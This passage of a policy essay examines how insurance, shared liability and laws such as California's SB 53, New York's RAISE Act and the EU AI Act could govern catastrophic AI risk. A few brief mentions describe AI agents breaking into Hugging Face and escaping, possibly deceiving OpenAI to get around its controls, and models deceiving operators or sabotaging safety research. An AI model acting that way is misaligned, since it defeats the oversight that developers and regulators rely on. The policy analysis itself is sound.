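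Competition makes it harder for insurers to invest in their clients' safety. If an insurer spends $1 million teaching a company to prevent accidents, a rival that didn't pay for the training can offer the safer company a lower premium. *The Dark Side of Insurance* (Avraham and Porat, 2023) argues that insurers as a group profit from danger. For example, the ransoms they pay to hackers fund more attacks, which increase demand for insurance. Other scholars dispute that insurers deliberately keep risks high, and any single insurer still gains from fewer claims on the policies it has already sold.

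Cyber insurance is probably the closest precedent for AI, and it is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how each step broke down:

- Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers lacked data. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums.
- Insurers judged security mainly from questionnaires, partly because customers disliked closer inspection and could go elsewhere.
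- They based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so better security often earned no discount.
- Lawyers supplied by the insurers sometimes kept the details of an attack out of the record, in case a victim sued. Insurers then couldn't learn which safeguards had failed.

The last problem is the most worrying for AI. A liability insurer saves money when its customers harm fewer people, but also when victims can't prove their case. Trout accepts this and therefore favours strict liability, which leaves less to argue about in court. Under negligence, an insurer that covers a whole industry may even prefer low industry standards, because they make its customers easier to defend.

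One good reply to the sceptics is that an insurer can insist on a precaution even if it can't price it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to establish multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) as a standard precaution. Trout adds that even a crude premium makes risky activity more expensive. A premium based on size gives developers a reason to expand more slowly, though it charges careful and careless developers of the same size the same amount.

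Abraham and Schwarcz partly agree with Trout. They accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses, and Trout doesn't expect the ordinary insurance market to do much about AI catastrophes. Their disagreement with Trout is about whether a government could design a better market.

### The Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents

The United States designed one for nuclear power. In the 1950s, utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance, and insurers wouldn't offer enough of it. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which it has since amended several times and extended to 2065. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. Money for the public after an accident at a large reactor comes in stages:

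1. The owner's private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every site must have this cover, and a single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells it. The average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year.
2. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. This adds about $15 billion.
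3. If that might not be enough, each owner can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor.
4. The industry's liability then stops, at a total of about $16.3 billion. Congress has to decide whether victims receive anything more, and where the money comes from.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds that owners pay their shares at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. In return for the cap, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. No accident has yet required payments beyond the first stage. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost the insurers about $71 million.

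Critics call the cap a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar American accident. Someone else would bear the rest, so owners have too little reason to prevent such an accident. The Act in effect makes even a rich utility judgment-proof above the cap. Supporters reply that the Act gives victims an assured source of money, which ordinary lawsuits might not provide as quickly, or at all.

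The shared payments can also weaken owners' incentive to prevent accidents whose damages fall below the cap. In the second stage, the owner that caused the accident pays no more per reactor than a careful owner elsewhere. Owners still have some reason to be careful, because they would lose their own reactor in an accident and the pool's engineers inspect each site and add a surcharge for poor results. But the surcharge applies to a premium of roughly $1 million, which is small for a nuclear plant.

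On a more favourable reading, the pool gives every owner a reason to watch the others. Suppose a badly run reactor has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole pool. That risk costs the owner of any other reactor an expected $166,000 a year, and all the other owners together nearly $16 million, which would pay for many inspections. But these sums are modest, so fear of another meltdown probably did more than the pool to make operators support the institute that grades their plants.

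Both readings can be correct, since the pool encourages owners to supervise each other and the cap limits how much they care about the worst accidents. The arrangement would be harder to copy in the AI industry, which has far fewer companies. Raising $15 billion takes $158 million from each of 95 reactors, but it would take $3 billion from each of five AI developers.

### Shared liability for AI developers

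*Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something similar for AI, called shared residual liability. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest. Friedman modeled this on the associations through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that fails. Unlike nuclear owners, developers would pay according to how risky they are, which a formula might estimate from the computing power they use and their revenue from AI.

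Suppose developer X, the earlier company with $50 billion in assets, could halve a 0.1% yearly chance of a $250 billion disaster by taking a $100 million precaution. X wouldn't pay for the precaution alone, because it would save X only $25 million a year. But four other developers would owe the $200 billion that X couldn't pay, so the precaution would save them a total of $100 million a year. That gives them good reason to press X to take it, or to pay most of the cost themselves.

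Friedman hopes that developers would respond by monitoring each other, sharing safety research or forming a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done despite competing for clients. The government would not have to specify the precautions, and more money would be available to compensate victims.

But the proposal has several risks, including free riding. If the four developers' shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the precaution saves them $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million a year. None would save enough to pay the $100 million alone, and each would like the others to supervise X. Four companies can probably reach an agreement, but X could refuse to cooperate, since the plan doesn't increase X's losses. The others would need a contract or a law giving them the right to inspect it.

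The formula could also fail to reward safety, because it relies on computing power and revenue, which measure a developer's size. A developer that doubled its safety spending would still owe the same share of the cost of a rival's disaster, so its main financial reason to improve would have to come from its peers or its own liability.

Collusion is another danger. Developers that inspect each other's training plans and agree on safe release dates would also be well placed to fix prices or delay a product that threatens all their businesses. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what safety cooperation antitrust law allows. An exemption would have to permit sharing safety information without permitting price-fixing or anticompetitive delays, and someone would have to monitor compliance.

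Shared liability could also keep out new companies. A start-up worth $2 billion that trained a frontier model might become liable for part of a disaster at a company fifty times its size. Investors would hesitate to fund it, and established developers could lobby for membership rules that made entry even harder. Exempting small companies would protect competition, but it would leave out some of those least able to pay for their accidents. Scaling each company's share to its size, as Friedman suggests, reduces the barrier to entry but doesn't remove it.

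A large enough bill might bankrupt careful developers along with the careless one. In the example, the developer with a 40% share would owe $80 billion for harm it didn't cause. Price-Anderson avoids this by capping each owner's payment. An AI version would probably need a cap too, which would again leave the largest losses to the public.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

Insurers are currently pulling back from AI risk more than they are taking it on. Most policies still don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that this omission could lead to disputes over claims for cyberattacks, professional mistakes and harm to third parties. American courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, so insurers may be covering more than they have charged for.

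Many insurers are responding to AI risk with exclusions. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes insurers preparing them. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Doyle has an interest in keeping it available. But Gregory Allen, an independent researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, shares his concern and proposes four government measures to support the market. Allen's paper, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), presents insurance as a way to speed up the use of AI, which is a different aim from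 making frontier models safer.

Some insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. In a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, Trout lists four start-ups that provide such cover or help insurers to price it: Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). These policies mostly suit businesses that build or use AI products and face risks such as a chatbot misquoting a price or an agent deleting a customer's files.

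AIUC has also written its own safety standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and uses it in deciding whom to insure. A good precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity and which went on to test and certify electrical products. Such a standard deserves more trust if the company behind it loses money when a certified product fails. If the company mainly earns fees or commissions while other insurers pay the claims, it has much the same conflict of interest as an auditor.

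The most detailed account of this market is *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), written by academics and staff from insurers, brokers and AI companies. It suggests that individual businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. It also gives reasons for doubt, which are more persuasive because they count against the industry's own product: AI agents' abilities are improving faster than their reliability, and past claims quickly become a poor guide to future ones.

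Their most serious point for catastrophic risk is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay close to $100 million nearly every year and can set its premiums accordingly. But if a quarter of those customers use the same model and a fault in it leads them all to claim, the insurer owes $2.5 billion at once.

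Insurers protect themselves against such losses with limits and exclusions. Trout wrote in a 2025 article that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. California's definition of a catastrophe starts at $1 billion in damage, more than three times the higher figure. Insurers therefore have little money at stake in the largest AI accidents and little reason to try to prevent them.

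### Making developers buy insurance

A government could change that by making cover compulsory, but much would depend on how it designed the requirement. Trout contrasts two versions. A weak one would apply to many companies, require each to carry about $100 million of cover and allow the usual exclusions. Insurers would compete to sell cheap policies, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what claims arrived.

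In the stronger version, only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only for specified catastrophes. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover, without exclusions such as those for biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. The insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. A developer couldn't use a captive, an insurer it owns, because a captive would have no independent reason to object to its parent's plans.

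Ordinary insurers are unlikely to offer this. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the coverage limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover and to refuse much beyond $500 million. A nuclear site pays about 0.2% of its limit. At 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford. A $100 million precaution would pay for itself within a year if it persuaded the insurer to halve that premium.

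But such a high price would mostly reflect the insurer's uncertainty. If the true annual chance of a $2 billion claim were 0.1%, expected claims would be only $2 million a year. The developer would get its discount only by showing the insurer convincing evidence, and auditors can't yet provide much evidence about catastrophes. Compulsory cover would at least give an insurer with $2 billion at risk a reason to pay for better tests.

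Trout's preferred insurer is a mutual owned by the developers. If the developers can't agree, the fallback is a forced pool of ordinary insurers. A mutual could fund shared safety research and borrow engineers from its members. It would also share some weaknesses of other industry bodies, because the companies it inspects would own it. The strict rating requirement is meant to stop the developers from demanding premiums that are too low.

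This plan does less to solve the judgment-proof problem than one might expect. Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion for one company, and Alphabet could pay that itself. For the richest developers, the benefit would be that an outside insurer considers disasters that executives in a race tend to ignore. For smaller developers, insurance would also help pay for damages they could not cover themselves. Criminal misuse would remain hard for insurers to handle, because attackers change their methods in response to safeguards and insurers have struggled with such risks before.

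Losses above $20 billion would need another source of money, such as **catastrophe bonds**. Investors in these bonds earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, and that money pays the claims. Google's parent already uses such bonds for earthquakes. Payouts would be harder to settle for AI, because scientists can measure an earthquake within minutes but investors and victims might argue for years about whether an AI model had caused a pandemic. A simpler trigger, such as a number of deaths, would allow faster payouts but would also cover pandemics unrelated to AI. The bond's price could still be informative, because investors would have to estimate the risk.

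The last resort is a **state backstop**, in which the government pays for losses above a set amount. Governments often end up paying after a disaster anyway, and committing to do so in advance can persuade private insurers to cover losses below that amount. The United States did this for terrorism after 2001. But that programme charges nothing in advance and recovers money at roughly flat rates afterwards, and Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than similar schemes abroad did. Tran questions whether taxpayers should underwrite private AI companies whose products, unlike vaccines, don't clearly provide a public good.

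Trout proposes that the government charge developers in advance according to their risk, like a tax on dangerous activity. It could collect the money even for disasters that no insurer could survive. But to set the charge, a government agency would have to judge how dangerous each developer is, which private insurers were supposed to do in its place.

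## Laws that make companies follow their own safety rules

A government can make every AI developer write down its safety rules and follow them, even if it can't judge how dangerous each developer is. California, New York and Illinois have taken this approach with large developers, which must publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents and not mislead people about their risks. Each developer still decides most of what its framework contains, including how much danger is acceptable and which safeguards to use.

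The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed this kind of law for companies in general in 1982 and called it enforced self-regulation. He also wanted a regulator to approve each company's rules before they took effect, which the American AI laws don't require.

### What a law adds to a promise

The developer in the earlier example promised to finish its tests before a release and could save $200 million by breaking that promise. Without a law, it would risk its reputation and perhaps stricter regulation later. Under a law like California's, the state could also fine it, even if the model never hurt anyone, whereas a negligence suit requires that someone was harmed.

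The developer is also more likely to get caught breaking its own safety rules. The law requires it to publish a report on each new model, and forbids it to lie in that report or punish certain employees for going to the authorities. The law covers companies that wouldn't have made safety commitments voluntarily, so a careful developer no longer has to compete with large rivals that have no safety framework.

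Under these laws, one developer can promise much less than another. Suppose developer A's framework requires 200 hours of expert testing before each release, while developer B's requires "appropriate" testing. If A does 150 hours and B does 20, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't. A's lawyers will advise it to write its next framework more like B's.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2026) points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones framework" that describes its practices in general terms. California has no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

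A company can also rewrite its framework. In California, it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so the public could learn of a weaker rule weeks after the company released a model under it. No one has to approve the justification. Changes like those Anthropic and OpenAI made to their frameworks would be legal if the company published and explained them.

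Still, there is some evidence that compulsory planning works even when companies write the plans. The economist Lori Bennear found in 2007 that factories in American states that required such plans for toxic chemicals cut their releases more than factories elsewhere. A manager who has to list every place where chemicals escape may find leaks that are cheap to stop. But planning gives a company much less reason to adopt an expensive safeguard that mainly protects other people.

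### What SB 53 requires

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The table summarises the main duties in AGORA's copy of the statute.

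| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model's uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | By release |
| Add summaries of risk assessments and of outsiders' part in them | Large developers | By release |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review at least yearly |
| Send the state a summary of risks from using models internally | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
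| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always |

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards those thresholds trigger, the security of unreleased model weights and the use of outside assessors. The statute doesn't set any of the thresholds. A developer could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it hires them when it sees fit.

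The definition of catastrophic risk is stricter than some companies' own. It excludes dangerous information that people could find elsewhere, unless the only other sources are AI models. A developer therefore can't excuse a model that helps people build weapons by pointing to a competitor's model that gives the same help. The "uniquely enable" condition in Meta's framework seems to allow that excuse.

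The duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. Loss of control over a model also counts only if it kills or injures someone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't injure anyone, so their escape wouldn't qualify on that ground. It might qualify if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

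The public won't see the incident reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names.

The whistleblower rules are stronger. An employee who works on the risk of critical incidents can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules don't cover employees on unrelated teams who notice a danger, though California's general whistleblower law protects any employee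 who reports a violation.

Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, although smaller ones also have to publish reports and disclose incidents. The law has no liability shield, so victims keep every right to sue that they had before.

One clause in California's law could give a voluntary federal standard legal force. The state's Office of Emergency Services may accept a federal guidance document on incident reporting in place of California's own rules if the document is at least as strict. A developer violates California law if it chooses to follow the document and then fails to, even if no federal agency could have punished the failure.

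### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version the following March, according to Cooley. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It adopted the same revenue test for large developers and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

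The remaining differences mostly make New York's law stricter. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that developers have 72 hours to disclose an incident instead of 15 days, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. That office could in theory require more informative frameworks, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise software companies based in California as rigorously as a federal agency could. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, the attorney general can sue a large developer, but the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

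Illinois is the only one of the three that requires independent audits. Auditors must be competent and follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for frontier AI, and the law doesn't explicitly let an agency write them. The developers also pay the auditors. Bullock calls the audit provisions well designed but expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble, much as they did in Gujarat.

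### Penalties and revenue

These penalties are tiny for the companies they cover. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The table compares the maximum that developer could owe under each law and under a federal bill discussed below.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% |
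| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | 0.006% |
| RAISE Act before the amendment, repeat violation | $30 million | 0.06% |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation lasting a year | $365 million | 0.7% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover | 3%, or $1.5 billion |

The developer in the example would save $200 million by skipping its tests. California would have to prove 200 violations, each at the maximum penalty of $1 million, to cancel that saving. One violation costs even the smallest company in the top tier, with revenue just over $500 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

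Besides the fine, a company that broke its own framework would face bad publicity, and a later victim could use the breach as evidence of negligence. SB 53 probably deters companies mostly by making breaches easier to discover.

### The first alleged breach

A watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project said the framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its operators or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

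OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model couldn't. It admitted that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

The case shows how much a company gains by writing its own rules. Courts tend to read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't tell them to treat a developer's safety framework the same way. Such a rule would give developers a reason to write clearly. Clear wording wouldn't have settled everything here, though, because OpenAI also said it has no definitive way to measure a model's long-range autonomy and relies on indirect tests.

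Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public since, and California's November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws.

### The European version

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Unlike under SB 53, a developer that wrote a lenient framework and followed it perfectly could still be breaking the law. The EU presumes that a model is powerful enough for these duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

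Because "assess and reduce" is vague, the Act relies on two kinds of more detailed standard. One is the code of practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and civil society. Following it is one way to show compliance. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks it will accept, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It has to consider four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The developer still sets its own risk levels, but it has to justify them to the AI Office, which can disagree.

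Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show that it meets them in some other way, which brings more questions from the regulator.

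A harmonised standard carries more legal weight than the code. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, with industry experts doing much of the drafting. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Signing the code creates no such presumption and is closer to offering evidence of care.

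The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

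Late standards have delayed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and companies complained that they couldn't prepare for rules whose details didn't exist. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The Parliament and the member states backed those dates the following spring. When legislators leave the details of a law to private committees, slow committees can delay the law, which gives an industry that dislikes a rule a reason to work slowly.

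### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The most detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act. It copied much of SB 53, including the revenue test and the definition of catastrophe. It added penalties of up to $1 million a day (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

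Bullock called the draft the best federal framework so far, mainly because it would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for companies' safety frameworks and license the auditors. That would have addressed the main weakness of SB 53. But he found no clear consequence for a developer that hired an auditor and then ignored its advice. He also doubted that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, would make the work a priority.

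The sponsors revised the frontier provisions and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents, including thefts of weights and losses of control that injured nobody.
- A large developer would also publish a framework that met federal minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework. This tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years.
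- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards were good enough.

The last duty goes well beyond checking whether a company kept its commitments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than the Hand formula for negligence. Suppose a model has $50 billion in expected benefits and $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $1 billion safeguard would remove $9 billion of that harm. The model would pass the Act's test without the safeguard because its benefits already exceed its expected harm. Under the Hand formula, a developer that omitted it would be negligent because the safeguard costs less than the harm it would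 prevent.

Private verifiers would keep a large role. Each would propose its own tests and methods, and a new under secretary of commerce would decide whether they were adequate. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a good reason to report problems. However, developers would still hire their own verifiers, so the bill relies on conflict-of-interest rules and yearly reports to Congress to keep verifiers independent.

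The under secretary could raise the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations but not lower it. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a dangerous model might one day fall below the threshold, and only Congress could then extend the law to cover it.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing and go to court, and violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way. The government would therefore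 have to give reasons, which it didn't have to do in the same way when it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office quotes supporters of the FRONTIER Act who say it would give developers one clear national standard and spare start-ups from the rules (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said the country needed one that could pass. In *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, ARI welcomes some of the revisions but objects that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

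Trahan published a summary of another version on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

### The Senate talks and other proposals

Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, have discussed a different approach. Developers would have a duty of care that requires them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to ask for proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

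This duty would work much like negligence law, but it would apply even if no one had been harmed. The company would choose its precautions, but following a weak framework wouldn't satisfy the duty. Officials would still have to decide what is reasonable, and would probably look to industry standards, as courts do. The senators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, which would leave less for private auditors to do.

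By late September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Cruz saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election.

Opponents blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. A permanent board could give the government its own experts and make it less reliant on what companies and their auditors chose to report. Gadinis's worry about an agency under White House control would apply to such a board unless Congress protected its members from dismissal.

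Anthropic has drafted a federal bill too. Careful companies have good reason to want a law that binds their rivals, as DNA suppliers did, but a company that drafts the law can choose duties it already meets. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

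### Should federal law override the states?

The argument over preemption has delayed these bills as much as the argument over safety. Supporters of a single standard say that a developer shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules for one model. The burden is still fairly light because the three state laws are so similar, but it could grow. Bullock adds that only the federal government has the expertise and legal authority to regulate something this complicated, and that it needs to start building capacity before a crisis.

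Brad Carson, the president of ARI and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into a ceiling. States can respond to a new danger by adding to a federal minimum, but if federal law also sets the maximum, everyone has to wait for Congress. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that states have also been useful for trying out different approaches. The federal bills borrow heavily from what California tried first.

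Bullock would accept Congress replacing the state laws on transparency, audits and incident reports with stronger federal ones. The June draft went further, because nobody could predict how courts would interpret "specifically regulating". He concluded that the draft, as written, would do more harm than good. Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, reports that the sponsors responded to such criticism. The July bill would override state rules only on those three subjects and would preserve generally applicable laws, which should include negligence. State attorneys general could choose to help enforce the federal rules. Other House plans would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

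The July version comes close to the trade Bullock wanted, but it could leave a gap between state and federal duties. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If preemption took effect immediately, SB 53's duties would lapse before the federal ones began, and developers could release several new models in between. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement applied.

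The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect. Any bill that hasn't passed by then will have to start again.
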